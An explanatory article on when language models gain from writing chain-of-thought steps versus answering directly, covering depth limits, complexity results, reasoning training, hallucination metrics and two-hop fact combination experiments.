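# Reasoning step by step or answering directly: what language models gain and lose, and what reasoning training does to hallucination

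## What it means for a language model to answer directly or to reason first

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next piece of text well across a very large collection of documents. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The model can answer a question directly, with no written steps before the answer, or it can first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought.

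Writing out reasoning steps takes time and money, but on some problems it lets a model get the right answer when it would otherwise get a wrong one. Developers therefore train many models to write long chains of thought. This training may also make models less factually reliable. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, report growing evidence that models trained this way state falsehoods more often, but note that researchers still disagree about whether this holds for models that received the full course of training.

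### Tokens and the forward pass

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. Each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Every layer transforms the numbers, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. A single run through the stack is called a forward pass and produces one token. The software adds that token to the end of the text, and the next forward pass takes the longer text as input.

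Developers fix the number of layers when they build a model, so a forward pass has the same depth whether the user wants the capital of France or the product of two eight-digit numbers. If the model has to answer immediately, and each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, all the steps must fit within those layers.

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) traced part of the difficulty that language models had with arithmetic to this limit, and proposed having the model write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". Their example is the sum of 29 and 57. A model that answers directly has to produce the 8 of 86 first, although the 8 depends on the carry from adding 9 and 7. In the scratchpad, the model works from right to left. It writes down 6 and a carry of 1, adds 2, 5 and the carry to get 8, and then states the sum. Once the carry is written down,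 later forward passes can use it and have all their layers free for the next step. The written steps thus provide both extra sequential computation and a memory for intermediate results.

This account still fits today's models. Hu and colleagues cite work in which models trained to reason used about as much of their depth per token as the models they were trained from, so the improvement came from generating longer text rather than from deeper computation at each token.

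### Asking for steps

Nye and colleagues mostly trained their models to use the scratchpad. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write out steps through the prompt alone. They put a few solved problems, with the working written out, before the real question, and used eight for most of their arithmetic tests. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three. When the example gave only the answer, 11, the model got a new problem about a cafeteria's apples wrong. When the example included the working (two cans make 6 balls, and 5 plus 6 is 11), the model wrote out its own working for the apples and reached the correct answer, 9.

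Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the steps mattered. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. These dots, called filler tokens, give the model more forward passes but no written reasoning. In another variant, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both variants performed about as well as direct answering, so the benefit for those models seems to have come from writing meaningful steps before the answer. The benefit also depended on model size. Models well below about 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

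In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the solved examples as well. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. This raised accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

### Training for steps

Reasoning training changes a model's parameters, whereas prompting changes only how a finished model is run. The resulting reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, even when no one asks for one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found no obvious difference in architecture between most reasoning models and earlier chat models.

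One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate worked solutions. Developers collect problems with such solutions and adjust the model's parameters to make each successive token of the solution more probable. The text of each chain of thought in the collection is called a trace.

In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own attempts, and the developers reward the good ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an influential paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. The researchers started with a model that had learned only to predict text. Without first training it on worked solutions, they gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. The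 reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is called an outcome reward.

The training worked by comparing attempts at the same problem. For each question the model produced 16 attempts, and the algorithm gave each attempt *i*, with reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, an advantage

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

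Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0, ignoring the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that group. Over 10,400 such steps, the model's responses grew steadily longer, and it checked its work and tried alternatives more often. Its average score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

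This type of reward favors guessing over admitting ignorance. An abstention, which means saying "I don't know" or declining to answer, earns the same zero for correctness as a wrong answer, while a guess has some chance of being right. DeepSeek applied this reward to problems with checkable solutions and not to questions about obscure facts, so only experiments can show whether a habit of guessing carries over to those questions.

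A third method is distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used it to produce smaller reasoning models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba did the same in two stages. Alibaba first trained small models on responses from larger ones. Each small model then wrote its own responses, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of a larger model. According to the report, this took a tenth of the computing time of the full procedure.

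Most developers combine these methods. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning traces mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek began training DeepSeek-R1 with thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning on both reasoning and ordinary writing, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless responses. The largest Qwen3 models also went through four stages, and their initial worked solutions came from an earlier reasoning model, so even the imitation stage was partly distillation. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, point out that data, rewards and optimization often change together between recipes. If two models with different recipes differ in how often they are wrong, a label such as "RL-only" therefore cannot explain why on its own.

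### Switching the steps off

Some models can either reason first or answer directly with the same parameters. The Qwen team added this ability in the third stage of training by fine-tuning the reasoning model on a mixture of examples with a chain of thought and examples whose reasoning section is empty. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the user's software turns reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning section before the model begins writing, so that the model goes straight to the answer.

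Users can also set a limit on the length of the reasoning. When a Qwen3 trace reaches that limit, the software stops it and inserts a sentence saying roughly that time is short and the model must answer now. The Qwen team did not train the model to do this, but found that it could still answer from incomplete reasoning. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which tested models that accept images and video, gave them no notice of a limit. It let each model write up to 2,048 tokens, cut the trace at a chosen point, closed it and read off the answer. Of its 21 open models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, 13 had an official reasoning mode. Several of these were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate with the trace cut to zero tokens than with reasoning officially switched off, apparently because the prompts differed slightly, even though the model wrote no reasoning steps in either case.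 Experimenters who report a result with "no reasoning" therefore need to say how they prevented it.

A reasoning budget can also change how often a model acts without making its actions more accurate. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests whether teams take the right actions on a bomb that can change as they work. One model played 216 episodes under each of three settings and succeeded in 20.4% with reasoning off, 30.6% with at most 4,096 tokens of reasoning, and 59.7% with no limit. Between off and the 4,096-token cap, the episodes that ran out of time fell from 75 to 41, and those that ended in a wrong action rose from 97 to 109. Successes and errors both increased because the teams acted more often.

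Comparing one model with reasoning on and off shows how the written steps affect its answers. Finding out what reasoning training did to the model requires comparing it before and after that training, because the training shaped the parameters used in both modes.

Several leading commercial models no longer let users turn reasoning off, which rules out comparing the same model with and without it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, requests to Claude Fable 5.2 return an error if they try to disable reasoning or fill in the beginning of the model's reply. Users can set only a level of effort, and the model determines when and how much to reason. In Anthropic's tests, a line in the prompt asking for an immediate answer did not stop it from reasoning at medium effort or above. Anthropic also lists reasoning as "always on" for Claude Opus 5.5, but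 not for the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, users can set reasoning to zero in GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists low, medium and high levels for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Google Cloud states that users cannot turn reasoning off in Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro.

OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their defaults in opposite directions. OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5.1 had no off setting, while GPT-5.1 had reasoning off by default, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered without reasoning unless a user requested it. Its successor, Opus 5, reasons by default, though users can still turn reasoning off at some effort levels, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. If a model's reasoning can't be turned off, an experimenter can only compare less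 reasoning with more.

### Hallucination and how to count it

A hallucination is a claim stated as fact that is false or that the supplied source does not support. The first part of this definition applies to closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its parameters alone, without a search or a document. If the model is asked when a minor composer died and states the wrong year, it has hallucinated. The second part applies when a user supplies a source, such as a contract to summarize. Yu and colleagues call the two standards factuality and source faithfulness, and note that a true statement can fail the second if it comes from outside the document. A model may do well by one standard and badly by the other.

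Neither standard addresses whether the trace explains how the model reached its answer. Yu and colleagues stress that a displayed chain of thought is generated text and may not record the computation that led to the answer. A wrong answer can follow from a false premise, a bad inference or both, and one cannot tell which from the final answer alone.

Testers usually sort a model's responses to closed-book questions into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by a total, which is commonly all the questions, the questions the model attempted, or the questions it did not answer correctly (the wrong answers plus the abstentions). With the last total, the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it does not give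 the right one.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose that two models each face the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 40 |
| Abstentions | 45 | 10 |
| Wrong answers over all questions | 15% | 40% |
| Wrong answers over attempted questions | 27% (15 of 55) | 44% (40 of 90) |
| Wrong answers over questions not answered correctly | 25% (15 of 60) | 80% (40 of 50) |

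Model B answers more questions correctly than model A but also hallucinates more by every measure, so which model looks better depends on whether a reader sees accuracy or hallucination rates. The size of the gap in hallucination rates depends on which questions the rate is calculated over. B's rate is less than twice A's over attempted questions, but more than three times A's over questions not answered correctly.

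The measures can rank two models in opposite orders. A model that answered all 100 questions and got 95 right would have a rate of 5% over both all questions and attempted questions, far better than A. Its rate over questions not answered correctly would be 100%, because it never abstained on the five it missed.

B's ten additional correct answers don't have to reflect additional knowledge either. If A had guessed on its 45 abstentions and been right ten times, it would have matched B's 50% accuracy with the same knowledge as before, and its wrong answers would have risen from 15 to 50.

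## Checking whether a number is prime: calculations that need written steps

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime, then justified the answer by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 does not divide 9677. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports this example and uses the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where a model commits to a wrong answer, then supports it with further false claims that it can recognize as false when shown them separately.

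### Answering first and justifying afterwards

The researchers wrote 500 yes/no questions for each of three tasks. The first asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. Every number was prime, no senator fitted and no route existed, so a model that answered wrongly had to make up a factorization, a senator or a flight to justify its answer.

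GPT-4 gave yes or no as its first token 95.7% of the time, and ChatGPT, an older OpenAI model, did so 98.4% of the time. When a model was wrong, the researchers took the false claim from its explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session. They also repeated the questions with Kojima and colleagues' line, "Let's think step by step", at the end. In the table below, error rates are percentages of all 500 questions, and the last column is a percentage of the wrong answers the model gave immediately.

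| Task | Model | Wrong, answering at once | Wrong, with steps first | False support recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | ChatGPT | 67.8% | 0.4% | 36.9% |
| Primes | GPT-4 | 74.8% | 7.4% | 92.5% |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 30.6% | 0% | about two-thirds |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 87.0% | 0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 82.0% | 27.8% | 96.6% |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 88.4% | 4.2% | 94.3% |

All the numbers tested were prime, so a model could have got full marks by always saying "yes". The test therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes primes from other numbers. GPT-4 did worse than a coin flip, which suggests a bias towards "no". The same bias would have helped it in the follow-up, where the right answer to "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" was also "no". The flight task is more convincing because GPT-4 wrongly said "yes" to the first question and then correctly said "no" to the second, and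 a bias towards one word cannot explain both answers.

Writing steps first removed most of the errors, but the remaining ones were of the same kind. GPT-4 gave 58 wrong answers with steps, and 55 of them contained a claim that it could separately recognize as false. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote partway through its steps that three flights left a city, when only two did, and the rest of its reasoning went wrong because of the invented flight.

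A model's written steps can also follow from an answer it has in effect already settled on. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes experiments that altered a model's internal activity to push it towards a chosen answer before it wrote any reasoning. In one puzzle, Mel finished a golf tournament above Ada, and Ada finished above Mya. Asked whether Ada finished first, the small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B correctly answered no. After the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that Mel finishing above Ada "means Ada finished above Mel", and reasoned from that to the wrong answer.

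The 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are out of date, and a reasoning model doesn't normally commit to an answer with its first word. But newer models can still make this kind of mistake with reasoning off. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks informally tested GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 on a single question. With reasoning off, all four recommended walking 100 feet to a car wash, which would leave the car behind. Their answers were identical word for word, so they hardly count as four separate results. With reasoning on, all but GPT-5.4 passed.

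Newer models are also better at spotting false claims. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) asked several models to find 346 false figures in the output of other AI agents. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, caught 51.4%, and the much newer Qwen3.5 caught 87.0%. A plausible false figure is hard to catch without access to the true one. Reasoning models still invent parts of a problem, as GPT-4 did with flights. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) traces errors in graph coloring, where connected points must get different colors, to such inventions.

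### Why one forward pass may not be enough

Zhang and colleagues blamed the wrong first answers on the fixed number of layers in a forward pass. A small problem shows how this limit works. Five positions hold the objects A, B, C, D and E, and a list gives pairs of positions that swap contents.

| Swap | Positions | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
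| 2 | 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 3 | 2 and 5 | C A E D B |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | A C E D B |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | A D E C B |
| 6 | 1 and 5 | B D E C A |

Object A ends in position 5. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, C would have ended there instead. A model that writes out each arrangement needs only the previous line and one swap to produce the next, however many swaps there are, while a model that answers at once has to work out the combined effect of all the swaps within its layers.

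A network could handle six swaps in fewer than six layers by combining swaps 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6 at the same time, and then merging the three results. Merging in pairs takes about 3 rounds for 6 swaps and 10 for 1,000. But the number of rounds grows with the list while the number of layers is fixed, so this method fails once the list is long enough.

To study whether a cleverer method could avoid this growth, theorists compare transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, with circuits of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations that must happen one after another. A problem belongs to the class TC<sup>0</sup> if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in that length. These gates can take any number of inputs, and some compute majority votes.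 In the class NC<sup>1</sup>, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. NC<sup>1</sup> contains all of TC<sup>0</sup>, and most complexity theorists believe it contains more. The theorems below assume this without proving it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, applied this to rearrangements of five objects. Tracking the objects through a list of such rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC<sup>1</sup>. A fixed-depth transformer with suitably limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> if it answers directly. If the two classes differ, no such transformer can track the objects through lists of every length. Five is the smallest number of objects for which the argument works.

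Written steps remove this limit. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth can use *T* steps to simulate any circuit with *T* gates. At each step, the transformer looks up the values of two earlier gates, computes the next gate and writes down the result. The proof allows different parameters for each input length, so it does not show that a single model can work for every length.

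A chain of thought adds little if its number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input length. A circuit can then try every possible chain in parallel and keep the one consistent with what the model would write, and there are few enough chains for the circuit to stay within the original class.

### How much the steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measured how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps. For an input of length *n* and *t*(*n*) written steps, they proved that

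TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*).

CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve in *t*(*n*) steps. The left side means that a transformer can do in *t* steps whatever a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can do in *t* steps. The right side means that a computer with memory proportional to *t* + log *n* could do anything the transformer does.

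A transformer that writes a number of steps proportional to the input length can therefore simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed set of states. The swap problem can be solved by a finite automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement of five objects. If the number of steps grows with the square of the input length, a transformer can decide whether a route exists through a network of one-way connections, which is the general form of the flight task. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

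The results showing what a transformer can do assume an idealized model, in which each attention head (the part of a layer that brings in information from other positions) gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the rest. Merrill and Sabharwal also slightly generalized how transformers rescale their internal numbers, and for the Turing machine result they stopped each position from attending to itself. The upper limits on what a transformer can do hold without these changes.

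Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, obtained similar results for school mathematics. They studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, using whole numbers modulo a prime so that each number could be one token. Assuming again that TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, a transformer of fixed depth cannot give the answers directly at every problem size, even if its width grows polynomially. But a transformer of constant size can write out the full solution, with five layers for the arithmetic and four for the equations. Feng and colleagues say that writing out the solution increases the transformer's "effective depth".

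These conclusions still stood in August 2026, when *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviewed the field, including newer work on the minimum number of steps that particular problems require. Networks can also gain serial computation without writing anything. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a transformer that passes its internal state repeatedly through the same layers can perform any deterministic computation that chain of thought can perform in the same number of rounds. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much serial computation a model can do without leaving readable text, so that AI companies can report how far their designs allow hidden reasoning.

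### What the theorems leave out

The theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their positive results don't show that a model can learn to use its steps effectively. Negative results do limit what a model can learn, since training can't teach it to compute something that no setting of its parameters can compute.

But the negative results apply to inputs of unlimited length, and real test questions are short. Only 2,262 primes lie below 20,000, and a large network could memorize them. Checking 9677 by hand takes at most 25 divisions, one for each prime up to 97, and these are independent, so a network could do them in parallel. Zhang and colleagues also didn't prove that primality lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>, even assuming the usual conjectures. They showed only that if it lies inside, it can be solved with very little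 memory. The theory fits the flight task better than the prime task, the paper's best-known example, and GPT-4's errors on small primes may come as much from what it had learned as from its depth.

Li and colleagues tested learning more directly by training small transformers from scratch on four problems, including combining rearrangements of five elements. Without written steps, accuracy on that problem mostly stayed near 20%, the same as picking one of the five elements at random. Even shallow networks learned it when trained with written steps.

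Training on worked steps also gives a network more information about how to solve the problem, which could explain the gain even if depth didn't matter. To test this, Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the correct intermediate results but didn't let them write the results down and use them as input. On the three problems that theorists believe are serial, these networks always did worse than the ones that wrote their steps, and the gap was largest for the shallowest networks. On the fourth, adding numbers modulo 7, they did well at moderate lengths, as expected for a problem that a network can solve in parallel. The researchers designed all the steps by hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would find useful steps on its own.

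### Replacing the results with asterisks

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) also tested whether the content of the steps matters, using large commercial models. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, they asked the models to decode shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "CAT" becomes "FDW". They used seven-letter strings that GPT-4 writes in two tokens, so to answer directly, it must decode three or four letters at once.

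GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when it answered directly, and averaged 32% when it decoded one letter per line. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters when it wrote out the steps, so it could do the underlying arithmetic.

The researchers then told GPT-4 to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In a second version, they first showed it a fully worked example and told it to think of the right letter without writing it. In both versions, GPT-4 did about as badly as when it answered directly. It had the extra forward passes, but the decoded letters never entered the text, so it couldn't read them back when it assembled the word. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' result for rows of dots.

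Later models can get something out of empty text. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that newer models do better at math without written reasoning if they receive filler tokens or several copies of the problem. The tests included arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. Such tokens give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they don't store a result that a later pass can start from. The asterisk result therefore holds for GPT-4 and doesn't extend to all models. (Whether filler helps with recalling facts is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

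### How errors add up

The model can also make a mistake at every written step. If each step has a 0.99 probability of being right and the model never corrects an error, the probability of getting all 50 steps right is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%. The probability is about 90% for 10 steps and 13% for 200.

Self-correction changes these figures a great deal. If the model repairs half of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.5% per step, and the model gets all 50 steps right about 78% of the time. If it repairs 90% of its errors, it gets them all right about 95% of the time. Both figures assume that the model never changes a step that was already right.

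In the cipher study, GPT-4's final answer sometimes differed from the letters it had just decoded, usually because it was biased toward familiar words. For common words with a shift of 13, the steps were wrong but the final answer was right in 55 of 100 cases. For nonsense strings with a shift of 4, this happened once, while in 14 cases GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly and still gave a wrong answer. Because this bias can introduce errors when the correct answer is an unlikely word, it is a poor substitute for checking the steps. Reasoning training can produce more deliberate checking, as DeepSeek found with R1-Zero.

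Snowballing makes errors harder to correct, because an error that stays in the text influences everything after it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this in long factual answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. The comparison used only answers that contained both kinds of claim, which reduces the chance that difficult topics explain the effect.

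The bigger models made fewer errors overall, but each error did proportionally more damage. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable describes how fast their answers deteriorate. On one benchmark, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75.2% for the largest, with 32 billion parameters. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported fell from 74% for the 0.6-billion model to 29% for the 8-billion model.

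In long calculations, the error rate per step may rise rather than stay constant. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on puzzles that involve turning one arrangement of 8 to 16 elements into another by swapping neighbors. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. All twelve models, including the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell below 50% accuracy somewhere between 19 and 31 swaps.

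Guo and colleagues fitted GPT-4o's results with an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every step. Under this formula, the chance of an error-free solution drops to 50% after about 22 steps, compared with about 35 at a constant 2%. They chose the parameters to match the accuracy curve, so the match does not independently confirm the formula. Longer puzzles might also be harder because the right swaps are harder to choose. However, the written arrangements suggest that the models lost track. The researchers compared them with the arrangements that the models' own swaps would have produced. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, the overlap fell from 0.83 at a depth of 5 to 0.04 at a depth of 50.

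The paper attributes these failures to extended reasoning itself, but its experiment doesn't establish that. None of its conditions made the models answer directly, and encouraging longer reasoning raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. The results show that long chains of exact steps become unreliable, but not whether the same models would have done better with fewer steps. The reasoning models also ran at medium effort, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced their models that were tested.

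Training did little to raise the limit in Llama 3.1 8B, the one model the researchers fine-tuned. After training on 5,000 worked solutions of the ideal length, it improved by 0.9 percentage points on puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps. Letting an ordinary program do the search helped far more. On the same puzzles, the twelve models scored between 17% and 42% with written reasoning alone, and between 76% and 94% when they could call an exact solver. Most of their remaining errors were mistakes in passing the problem to the solver or copying out its answer.

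## Two-hop questions: combining facts without writing the link

Written steps can also matter when a question involves no calculation. Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed Imagine and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Lennon, who links the two facts, the bridge. Lennon's name isn't in the question, so a model that answers directly has to retrieve it internally and then use it to retrieve Ono's.

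### Why the order of the layers matters

Earlier research suggests that a transformer stores each fact mostly in a few neighboring layers. In a forward pass, information moves only from the first layer towards the last. If a network stores the performer of "Imagine" around layer 10 and Lennon's spouse around layer 20, the first lookup produces "Lennon" in time for the second to use it. If the two facts are stored the other way round, "Lennon" only appears around layer 20, too late for the lookup of his spouse around layer 10.

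Writing the bridge down avoids this problem, because "John Lennon" then enters the next forward pass at the first layer, and the model can use all its layers for the second lookup.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, derived a rough prediction from this account. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the first fact needed would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time. A model whose only difficulty was layer order should therefore answer about half of all two-hop questions directly, or more if it stores some facts in several places.

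### Teaching models invented facts

A model might have read the answer to a real two-hop question, since many web pages mention both Imagine and Yoko Ono. Balesni and colleagues therefore invented 693 triplets, each made up of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on questions and answers about these people, with 30 wordings of each.

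For 450 of the triplets, the training data included the single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps. The models could learn from these examples how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts in training and were then tested on the two-hop questions.

The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote the bridge first. When they answered directly, all four scored at chance. The researchers also checked whether the models made the right city more probable without ranking it first. In Llama and Qwen, where they could measure this, the right answers had about the same probability as answers shuffled at random among the questions.

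This is far below the 50% that layer order alone would predict. To test the explanation, the researchers forced Llama to store the facts in the right order by training only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. They then trained the whole network on two-hop questions. Direct answers stayed close to chance.

Their second attempted repair added a training target at layer 10 that pushed the model's internal state towards the name of the bridge. The model met this target on the training questions but not on new ones, so it had apparently memorized particular bridges without learning to find others. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Llama could have made the second lookup if it had found the bridge.

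### When the facts do combine

The same researchers found that direct answers sometimes worked. When both facts about a triplet always appeared in the same training document, Llama answered some of the held-out questions correctly. It still did so when facts about three other triplets separated them, but with ten others its accuracy fell to chance. This is weak evidence of two lookups, because the model can learn to associate Russ directly with Showing from a document that mentions one and later the other.

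Llama also succeeded on some questions without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts, mixed with those of ten other triplets, so it didn't have to retrieve them from its parameters. Even so, models don't acquire this ability early in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt listed three people's birth years and, for each of them, another person born in the same year. The models had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Most stayed near the 33.3% expected from guessing, and only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of other text to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

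In Balesni and colleagues' study, models succeeded most clearly when they combined an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama, for example, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favorite language. Llama knew from pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing the intermediate step. No document could have linked the fictional person to Odersky, so the model must have combined the facts itself.

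### Retrieving the bridge and using it

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem is how the model represents the bridge. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born trains it to respond to "Hay" as an input. The internal state that produces the output may not work as the input to another lookup. If the model writes the name, the name becomes an ordinary input token.

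Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a very similar mechanism in small transformers trained from scratch on symbolic facts. The eight-layer networks saw every fact on its own, but saw two-hop examples built from only some of them. They learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been the second hop in other training examples. If they had seen that fact only on its own, they always failed, even though their lower layers had found the bridge correctly. When the networks learned a single fact, their lower layers retrieved the answer, so the upper layers learned only to turn it into an output, not to look anything up.

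This would explain both Llama results. Hay's birthplace was a second fact that the model had seen only on its own. The fact about Scala's creator came from pretraining, which presumably included many texts that combined such facts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried a repair that worked much better than the attempts on Llama. They made the upper four layers share their parameters with the lower four and passed the network's internal state through the stack a second time. The network could then use the lookup it had learned for ordinary input on the bridge as well, and could answer all the types of two-hop question in the test. It is less certain whether large models resolve one hop after another in successive layers, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether they do.

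### Shortcuts in tests with real facts

Invented facts make a correct answer easier to interpret, but fine-tuning a model on a few hundred of them differs from how models learn most of what they know. Tests with real facts avoid this problem, but a model may answer correctly without combining the facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could give that answer without retrieving 1984, either because "United States" often appears near Johansson's name or because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

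To remove the first shortcut, Yang and colleagues searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only the 7,232 questions whose starting name and answer never appeared in the same document. To remove the second, they asked each model the questions with the starting name or the whole description of the bridge left out, and excluded any it still answered correctly. They then scored each model only on the remaining questions for which it knew both single facts.

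GPT-4o got 7.6% of these questions right when it answered directly and 92.8% when it wrote out its steps. Models' direct scores were on average about three times as high on a comparable set without the precautions. The researchers also checked an older test, Compositional Celebrities, against a public training corpus and found that the starting name and the answer appeared together in the corpus at least once for 85% of the questions.

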